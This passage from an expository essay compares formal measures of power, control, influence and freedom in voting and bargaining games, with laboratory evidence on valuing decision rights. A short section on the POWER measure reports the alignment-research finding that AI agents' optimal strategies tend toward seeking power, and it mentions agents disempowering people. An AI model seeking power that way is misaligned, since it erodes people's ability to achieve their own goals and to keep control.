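The strategic power index is meant to detect advantages that voting indices miss. For example, the European Commission once proposed laws that all members of the Council had to approve. With five Council members, the usual voting indices give the Commission and each member a score of 1/6, because any of the six can stop a law. But only the Commission decides what the proposal contains. Similarly, when *a* can play *b* and *c* off against each other, the strategic power index gives *a* 1 and the other two 0.

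#### Power or luck?

Napel and Widgrén give another example, besides the leader's little brother, to show that the index mixes up power and success. Three players vote on whether to replace the status quo, 0, with −1 or 1. Player 1's ideal point is always 0, while the others' ideal points are equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The status quo loses only if Players 2 and 3 both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two cases out of nine. The average distance between the outcome and Player 1's ideal point is therefore 2/9, while for each of the other players it is 4/9. Player 1 appears to be the most powerful on this index, even though taking away Player 1's vote would never change the outcome.

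Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that the example misuses the index. They argue that one must assess power behind a veil of ignorance, with every ideal point and the status quo drawn independently and uniformly. This gives 81 possible situations, of which Napel and Widgrén kept only the nine that suit Player 1. They also argue that the little brother isn't a proper dummy, since his preferences depend on the leader's. In Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's view, he and Player 1 are both lucky, and the index measures power only when the distribution of preferences gives no player such luck.

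This reply works under its own assumptions, which are that a player's ideal point has the same distribution as the observer's and is independent of everyone else's. If the player's ideal point doesn't affect the outcome, the player's average distance from the outcome must then equal the observer's, so any score other than 0 shows that the player's preferences affect the outcome. But Schmidtchen and Steunenberg also recommend the index as a unified way to study power both before and after preferences are known. Once an analyst adds realistic information about who tends to agree with whom, the score can again reflect luck, and by their own account it then no longer measures strategic power.

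The publication game shows how much the score depends on the assumptions. Let the ideal point be 1 for someone who wants publication and 0 for someone who doesn't. The editor misses her ideal point only when she would accept but receives nothing, so her average distance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An observer who is equally likely to be for or against publication has an average distance of 0.5. The editor's score is therefore (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6, the same as her pivot probability. The author always wants publication and gets it 30% of the time, so his average distance is 0.7 and his score is (0.5 − 0.7)/0.5 = −0.4.

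Schmidtchen and Steunenberg would object that the author's ideal point doesn't vary as the observer's does. Napel and Widgrén mention a revised index that gives every player a separate observer. If the author's observer also always wants publication, the author's score becomes 0, even though he is pivotal half the time. The index doesn't measure this because it compares how often people get their way, and the author always wants publication.

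#### A Banzhaf measure in disguise

Felsenthal and Machover found that in simple voting the strategic power index is just the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. The proof uses a result by Penrose. *Discussion topic*, a note by Machover on voters who don't act independently, gives it as

ψ = 2ρ − 1,

where ψ is the probability that a voter is pivotal and ρ is the probability that the result agrees with the voter's vote. It holds if the voter is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. On the board of three, for instance, ρ is 3/4 and ψ is 1/2.

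Suppose that the bill, the status quo and all the ideal points are independent random points in a completely symmetric space, and each voter supports whichever of the bill and the status quo is closer. Let *R* be the average distance from a voter to the further of the two, and *r* the average distance to the closer. The voter gets the closer one with probability ρ = (1 + ψ)/2, so

Δᵢ = (1 − ψ)/2 × *R* + (1 + ψ)/2 × *r*.

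The observer gets the closer one half the time, so Δ_d = (*R* + *r*)/2. Substituting these into the index gives

Ψᵢ = ψ(*R* − *r*)/(*R* + *r*).

If the points lie on a circle of circumference 1, *R* is 1/3 and *r* is 1/6, so the constant is 1/3 and each member of the board scores 1/6. If there are only two possible states, with the bill at one and the status quo at the other, *r* is 0 and the index equals the Banzhaf measure.

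Felsenthal and Machover took the theorem as support for the Banzhaf measure, which yet another group of researchers had rediscovered. They also welcomed the index as a generalisation that could include facts about real voters. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg were happy with the theorem but thought it left out what makes the index strategic. The theorem assumes random bills, while in their games an agenda setter chooses the bill by working out what the others will accept. They are right, and no constant could turn the Banzhaf scores of *a*, *b* and *c* into 1, 0 and 0.

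They also question whether being pivotal is what people should care about. Following Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano, they argue that when a committee can only accept or reject outsiders' proposals, success is a better basis for choosing a voting rule than decisiveness. That may well be true, since members of such a committee presumably care more about good decisions than about being pivotal. But it is a reason to measure success separately from control.

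### POWER

Stavrianos's POWER measure is the best payoff an agent could expect, averaged over its possible goals. It comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Earlier work on single agents had found that, for many different goals, an agent's best strategy tends to involve seeking power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

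The editor's POWER is 0.15, since an editor of type *e* above 0 can expect 0.6*e* and one of a type below 0 can expect 0. The author's POWER is lower, at 0.09. Each party's POWER depends heavily on what the other does. The author's would be 0.32 if editors accepted everything and 0 if they rejected everything. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, first considered assuming that everyone else works against the agent whatever its goal. He instead chose to take the others' strategies as given, just as the single-agent version takes the state of the world as given.

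Suppose a journal automatically published every article, at no trouble to the author. His POWER would rise from 0.09 to 0.5, the average value of *a*, while his pivot probability would fall from 0.5 to 0. POWER also depends on the scale of the utilities, so doubling all of the author's payoffs would double it, although he would act as before.

This doesn't make POWER a bad measure of what it was designed for. Someone worried that AI agents will disempower people has reason to care about how well people can still achieve their goals.

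### When preferences are correlated

A bystander who reads the journal might have exactly the same taste as the editor but no say in anything, so the outcome would be the same if he had wanted something else. Neither influences the other; their tastes might match because they went to the same university. Since his taste reveals hers, it still provides the same 0.396 bits of information about publication and explains the same 42.9% of the variance. He gets his way as often as she does, so his strategic power index is 0.6 if the comparison is with an independent observer. If publication is worth as much to him as to her, his POWER is 0.15.

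Even if the bystander and the editor agree only 90% of the time, knowing whether the bystander is for or against still provides 0.22 bits of information, not much less than knowing the author's type does.

Diskin and Koppel's measure of control errs in the opposite direction. If we treat the bystander as a voter with no weight whose vote always matches the editor's, his control is 0, as it should be. But the editor's control is also 0, because her decision is no longer uncertain once he and the author have voted. The measure depends on how uncertain her decision remains given the others' votes, when it should depend on what she could have done.

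Redrawing a type can fail in the same way. If the analyst draws the editor's new type conditional on the bystander's, the editor gets the same taste again and the outcome never changes. The analyst has to draw it from the editor's own distribution, ignoring the bystander's type. This restores the editor's control of 0.30 and gives the bystander 0.

Rommeswinkel avoids the problem by requiring that the players' strategies be uncorrelated, so that any remaining connection between a player's strategy and the outcome comes from the game form. Suppose instead that the strategies are correlated, so that the Montgomery passenger walks whenever the driver would have called the police, and rides and refuses to stand whenever he would have obeyed the law. She never gets arrested, and her strategy perfectly predicts whether she walks or sits on the bus. Yet she can't sit whenever she likes, because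 refusing to stand would have put her in prison if the driver was one who would call the police.

Correlation also complicates what it means to change someone's preferences, because changing an author's type changes both his preferences and his evidence about the editor. In the earlier variant where editors tend to dislike what the keenest authors write, an author with weight *a* has a 1 − *a* chance of acceptance. At *a* = 0.9, he expects to gain 0.09 from a submission that costs 0.2, so he keeps his article. An author with *a* = 0.5 expects to gain 0.25, so he submits. But if the first author's weight fell to 0.5 while he still thought his chance was 10%, he would expect to gain only 0.05 and would keep his article. A measure of control over the outcome through preferences should include only the effect of the change in preferences.

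#### Voters who always agree

Pivot probabilities give the right answer for the bystander, but they can fail when voters agree too often. *Discussion topic* describes a committee of five that decides by majority and never splits three to two. No member is ever pivotal, so each has a pivot probability of 0. Machover thinks it would be absurd to conclude that all five are powerless. Measuring success instead doesn't help, because a member who had no real vote but happened to agree with a dictator would appear as powerful as the dictator. He suspects that the usual concept of power may be too individualistic for voters who don't act independently.

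Like the unanimous board of three, the committee clearly has control as a group, and it isn't absurd that no member has it alone. But pivot probabilities don't reflect why the members agree. If four of them copy the fifth, the fifth could reverse every decision by thinking differently.

*Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation* reports simulations of all possible voting games with up to six players. Both classical indices tended to overestimate power when votes were positively correlated. The Shapley-Shubik index was usually closer to the true pivot probability, which makes sense if one reads it as the index for voters with a common *p*.

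### When one agent shapes another's preferences

All the statistics would be the same if the bystander were instead a senior colleague whose taste the editor adopts, since his taste would still match hers in every case. But if this colleague had liked the article, the editor would have liked it too, and a keen author would have got it published.

Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, propose a measure that can tell the two cases apart. It asks how the chance of a motion's passing would change if a voter switched sides and the switch affected anyone whom that voter influences. In symbols, voter *i*'s influence is

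*D*ᵢ = P(*i* votes no) × [P(passes if *i* had voted yes) − P(passes, given that *i* votes no)] + P(*i* votes yes) × [P(passes, given that *i* votes yes) − P(passes if *i* had voted no)].

Bovens and Beisbart compare this to measuring the effect of a medical treatment. Patients who choose the treatment may differ from the rest in ways that affect recovery, such as wealth, so comparing the two groups' survival rates can mislead. Measuring the effect requires estimating how the treated patients would have done without the treatment and how the untreated would have done with it.

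Their example has three voters, each equally likely to vote yes or no, named after Supreme Court justices as a memory aid. Thomas follows Scalia's vote 90% of the time, and Ginsburg votes independently. If Scalia votes no, the motion passes only if both others vote yes, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If he had voted yes, Thomas would probably have followed, and the motion would have failed only if both others had voted no, also with probability 0.05. Scalia's switch raises the chance of passing from 0.05 to 0.95, so his influence is 0.9.

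If Thomas votes no, the motion likewise passes with a probability of 0.05. If he switched to yes, this would not affect Scalia, who has probably voted no as well. The motion would then pass with a probability of 0.55, so Thomas's influence is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5. Ginsburg's influence is only 0.1, because her vote changes the outcome only when the other two disagree.

Suppose instead that Scalia and Thomas agree 90% of the time because they have similar political views. The voting records are the same, but neither would change his vote if the other did. Scalia's influence drops to 0.5, while Thomas's and Ginsburg's stay at 0.5 and 0.1. When voters are independent and equally likely to vote either way, the measure equals the Banzhaf measure.

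Definitions like this are called interventional because they set a vote or a preference from outside and trace the effects, without treating the vote or preference as evidence about its causes. The same approach works for types in the publication game. The table compares the editor with the bystander and the senior colleague, who both always share her taste. In the last two rows, each person's taste is changed by intervention.

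| Measure | Editor | Bystander | Senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Strategic power index | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| POWER | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pivotal under intervention | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Outcome changes when the taste is redrawn | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The scores also depend on how much influence the colleague has. If the editor adopts his view 80% of the time and otherwise decides either way with equal probability, they agree 90% of the time. Switching his view then changes the chance of publication by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A bystander who also agreed with her 90% of the time, but had no influence on her, would still score 0.

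An interventional definition leaves open which effects to count. The earlier definition of control holds everyone else's preferences fixed, including the editor's taste, so the colleague has no control. If her taste can respond to his, he has as much control as she does. The stricter definition is useful for identifying who decides what happens to a submission, and the more inclusive one for identifying whose change of mind would have led to a different decision. Under both, the editor is still pivotal 60% of the time, even though her taste came from someone else.

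Some people would also say that Scalia gains influence from having a like-minded colleague, even if neither affects the other, because together they usually outvote Ginsburg. Bovens and Beisbart consider this a reasonable sense of influence, but their measure doesn't capture it. Dividing each voter's score by the total does, because Ginsburg's share shrinks as the other two agree more often.

The measure requires knowing who influences whom, and Bovens and Beisbart don't try to explain how to find this out. Voting records alone aren't enough to establish it, because if five voters always agree, any one of them could be leading the other four, or all five could think alike.

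## Control over one's own outcomes and over other people's

An author who controls whether his article appears may also control what happens to a colleague whose work it criticises. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, separate these two kinds of control and test in a laboratory how much people care about each. In their terms, a player has *freedom* if their type causes their own outcome, and *power* if it causes somebody else's. A player experiences *interference* if somebody else's type causes the player's outcome. Basteck and Lojkine also separate freedom from power over others, but they count the outcomes that an agent's preferences can produce, while Neri and Rommeswinkel measure how closely outcomes follow preferences.

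### Choosing a film

Neri and Rommeswinkel count a person as free only if, with different preferences, the person would have acted differently and got a different result. They require this because a person's actions can determine what happens to them even when they had no alternative.

Neri and Rommeswinkel's *Freedom, Power and Interference*, an earlier version of the same work, gives an example. On Tuesday, John and his siblings agree to go to the cinema on Sunday and to let John choose the film. The cinema will be showing a drama and a comedy, and nobody knows yet which they will want to see. John has freedom, because his preferences on Sunday will determine what he watches. He has power, because they will also determine what his siblings watch. He experiences no interference, because his siblings' preferences won't affect what he watches.

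Now suppose the cinema is showing only the comedy. John may still announce the choice and buy the tickets, but nobody's preferences affect what anyone watches. He has no freedom and no power, though he still experiences no interference. Neri and Rommeswinkel reach the same conclusion if both films are showing but John cannot prefer anything but a comedy.

The case of fixed tastes is more debatable. Braham and Holler would presumably say that John is able to choose the drama, just as Robinson Crusoe is able to watch the opera he hates. Neri and Rommeswinkel allow that their model could include hypothetical preferences, which would restore John's freedom. Whether John is free then depends on which preferences the analyst admits, as it does for control in general.

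### The measure

Let θ(*o*, *t*) be the probability that player *i* has type *t* and gets outcome *o*. Let θ(*o* | *t*) be the probability of *o* given *t*, and θ(*o*) the overall probability of *o*. These probabilities are the player's own beliefs. The player's freedom is

*F*ᵢ = Σₜ Σₒ *g*(*o*, *t*) θ(*o*, *t*) log₂[θ(*o* | *t*)/θ(*o*)].

If the weight *g* is always 1, the formula gives the mutual information between the player's type and the player's outcome. The weight can be lower where little is at stake, for example if John can choose only which of two screens to watch the comedy on. For power, the formula uses the player's own type and each other person's outcome, and adds up the results. For interference, it uses each other person's type and the player's own outcome, and again adds up the results.

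Suppose John has two siblings, *g* is 1, and each of the three is equally likely to prefer either film, independently of the others. The scores in bits are then as follows.

| Situation | John's freedom | John's power | Interference with John |
|---|---|---|---|
| John chooses between two films | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the comedy is showing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| John chooses but can only like comedies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
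| His sister chooses between two films | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three vote and the majority decides | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the Bayesian publication game, the outcome for both the author and the editor is whether the article appears. The author's freedom and his power over the editor are therefore both 0.281 bits. The editor's freedom, her power over the author and the interference the author experiences are all 0.396 bits.

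Because the measure uses mutual information, it does not detect some kinds of dependence. In the earlier café example, each person scores 0 for both freedom and interference, although each affects whether they meet.

### Bidding for the right to choose

A player might value freedom in addition to whatever it helps them get. Neri and Rommeswinkel represent such a player's total payoff as expected utility plus α*F*, where α is how strongly the player values freedom. They model attitudes to interference and power the same way, with coefficients β and γ. A negative β means the player dislikes interference.

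These attitudes affect what John would pay on Tuesday for the right to choose on Sunday, but not the final choice. Once he knows what he likes and is picking a film, no uncertainty remains, so every logarithm in the formula is 0.

In the experiment, either a bidder or her partner chooses one of two cards for both of them. One card is worth, say, 75 points to the bidder and the other 25, but she doesn't know which is which. If she chooses, she will see the values first and take the card worth 75. If her partner chooses, he will take whichever card suits him, and she will get 50 points on average.

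She names a bid from 0 to 100, and a computer draws a price from 1 to 100. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she pays the price and gets the right to choose. Since her bid doesn't affect the price, she does best by bidding what the right is worth to her. She bids 25 if she is risk-neutral and cares only about points. If she also likes freedom, with *g* = 1 and α = 10, winning is worth 10 more and she bids 35.

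But she would also bid 35 if she disliked interference (β = −10). Winning gives her one bit of freedom and spares her one bit of interference, so we can't tell from her bid which of the two she cares about.

### The experiment in Cologne

Neri and Rommeswinkel ran the experiment in October 2013 with 244 students, half of whom were bidders. Each card was equally likely to be good or bad for a given player, regardless of whether it was good or bad for the other. The player who chose could see which card was better for themselves but not which was better for the other player, so they could not choose out of kindness or spite.

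Each pair played 20 rounds with varying payoffs. In ten rounds, a winning bidder's choice of card would also affect her partner's payoff, which gave her power. In the other ten, the partner would get 70 points whichever card the bidder picked.

To test freedom separately from interference, 62 of the participants played a version in which a winning bidder found only one card, which was always good for her. As in the cinema with only a comedy, her partner's preferences could not affect her outcome, but neither could her own. The other participants played with two cards. To check attitudes to inequality, the partner also started with 100 points in only one of their two treatments.

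Participants can also bid high to avoid risk, because the winning bidder is certain of the good card. Neri and Rommeswinkel therefore had them choose between sure amounts and lotteries with similar payoffs. Someone who values an even chance of 75 or 25 points the same as a sure 45 should bid 30 for the right to choose. On average, participants bid 14 points more than their lottery choices implied.

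After estimating each participant's attitude to risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel put the average intrinsic value of the right at about 20% of the stake, which is the difference between the good card and the bad one. A model with aversion to interference best explained the bids of 56% of bidders in the two-card treatments and 77% in the one-card treatment. Most of the rest maximised expected utility. Bids did not differ significantly in rounds where winning gave power.

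The 56% is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the two-card treatments a liking for freedom and a dislike of interference predict the same bids. The 77% comes from only 22 people. The case against a liking for freedom therefore depends on comparing the treatments. If bidders liked freedom, they should have overbid by more when winning gave them a choice of cards, and they didn't. But in the round that Neri and Rommeswinkel report, the bidders who best fitted the interference model overbid by about 19 points in both versions, with a margin of error of about 9 points on the difference, so a liking for freedom could still account for almost half of the overbidding.

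Interference was possible in every treatment, so the only evidence of aversion to it is the gap between the bids and the lottery choices. Anything else that differed between the two tasks could have contributed to that gap. Neri and Rommeswinkel consider whether bidders were unsure how their partners would choose, but choosers picked the card that was better for them more than 98% of the time, and bidders had little reason to expect anything else. They also argue that fear of regret should affect both tasks equally.

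The estimated size of the effect also depends on the statistical model. For a typical bidder in a round with a stake of 100, the earlier version estimated the loss from not having the right at 35 points under one model and 10 to 12 points under a more flexible one.

A further difficulty is that the interference measure depends on how the outcome is defined. Neri and Rommeswinkel treat the chosen card as the outcome, although the cards mattered to participants only because of the points. If the outcome is instead the bidder's points, the game has the same structure as the café example. Her partner's type determines which card he takes, but it gives no information about whether that card is good for her, so the interference measure is 0. Under a definition based on being pivotal, there would be interference either way, because a partner with the opposite taste would have changed her payoff.

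### What bids can show about a definition

An experiment like this can show that people respond to the quantity a definition names, but not that the definition is correct. The definitions of freedom, power and interference would be no better or worse if nobody had bid extra, because a ruler who takes no pleasure in ruling still has power, and a subject who doesn't mind being ruled still experiences interference.

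The bids don't test the formula closely either. With two cards that are equally likely to be the bidder's favourite, winning the right gives her one bit of mutual information, a pivot probability of 1, and a probability of 0.5 that redrawing her type would change the card. All three measures are proportional to her chance of winning, so any of them would explain her bid equally well. An experiment could distinguish them by making one card her favourite 90% of the time. The mutual information would then fall to 0.47 bits and the redrawing probability to 0.18, while the pivot probability would still be 1.

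Neri and Rommeswinkel cite an experiment by Butler and Miller that bears on whether types or actions matter. It measured how much extra people demand before they let someone else determine their payoff. People demanded more when the counterpart knew the consequences and had a stake in them than when a random device decided. When the counterpart acted without knowing the consequences or having preferences about them, people demanded the same as with the random device. This suggests that people mind being subject to someone else's preferences more than being subject to someone else's actions. However, one result doesn't fit this interpretation, because people demanded even less than with the random device when the counterpart had preferences but couldn't foresee the consequences.

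### Reluctance to delegate

Earlier experiments had found that people keep decisions for themselves even when they could expect to earn more by delegating. In one by Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening, published in 2013, a principal could choose a card herself or delegate the choice to an agent. In two of the four treatments, the principal would get 40 points from her own favourite card and 35 from the agent's. A risk-neutral principal who cared only about points would always have delegated in those treatments, because the agent would then work harder to find a good card. The principals in the experiment delegated only 36% and 43% of the time.

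Neri and Rommeswinkel fitted their own model to these results. A principal with the estimated aversion to interference would never delegate in those two treatments, while one with the estimated preference for freedom or power always would. Aversion to interference is somewhat closer to what people did, although freedom and power better explained how hard the players worked.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this reluctance. A principal first states the minimum effort she requires from an agent before she will delegate. At that level, she should be indifferent between delegating and keeping control. Later she values two lotteries that, unknown to her, have the same payoffs and probabilities as those two options. If she values the delegation lottery at 160 points and the control lottery at 140, she must have valued control itself at 20. A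 large majority of participants valued control positively, but the design couldn't show whether they wanted to affect the agent or to avoid being affected by him.

To find out, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux repeated the experiment in France and Japan with different kinds of agent (*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, 2020). Some principals faced a human agent, some a computer program, and some a program that decided on behalf of a passive human. Principals valued control even when they faced a program, which has no preferences of its own and so can't interfere in Neri and Rommeswinkel's sense. The only significant motive in either country was what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision.

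This conflicts with the finding from Cologne, perhaps partly because the timing differed. The principals chose a project and a level of effort before they learned whose decision would count, so they had a decision to defend, whereas the bidders in Cologne didn't yet know which card they would want.

### Paying for power over others

None of these experiments found much desire for power, but *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) did, using a simpler design. Each of 288 students could accept $12.30 for themselves and the same for an anonymous partner, or give up as much as $2 to set the partner's payment anywhere between $0 and $16.30. Later they chose between the allocation they had picked and the one they had turned down. Since both payments were now fixed, someone who had enjoyed setting the partner's payment should no longer give up the money, while someone who cared about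 the amount the partner received should do so again. About 28% of participants paid only when they could set the amount, and 36% showed a taste for power in some form.

The taste for power almost vanished in a version where paying made a computer draw the partner's payment at random. This may explain why power didn't matter in Cologne, where a winning bidder affected her partner's payoff without knowing whether she was helping or harming him.

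Two more recent experiments complicate the link between power and preferences. In *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), participants could buy power over a partner's payment, with each dollar widening the range of payments they could set. They often bought a wider range than they used, and many spent as much to control worthless points shown next to the partner's earnings as to control the earnings themselves. An option that its owner never uses makes a menu larger but adds nothing to the mutual information between types and outcomes, so these purchases fit Basteck and Lojkine's idea of power better than Neri and Rommeswinkel's formula.

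Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people in six countries and looked, for each participant, for two ways of dividing money between strangers that the participant considered equally good. They found such a pair for 1,514 people, then asked what each would pay to choose between the two divisions instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Although these participants favoured neither division, 41.4% were willing to pay to choose, and 18.8% would have paid to avoid choosing.

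Those who paid gained control in the counterfactual sense, because if they had preferred one division, they could have chosen it. But their actual preferences couldn't determine which one they picked. They valued either control they had no use for or the act of choosing itself, which Neri and Rommeswinkel's definitions deliberately leave out.
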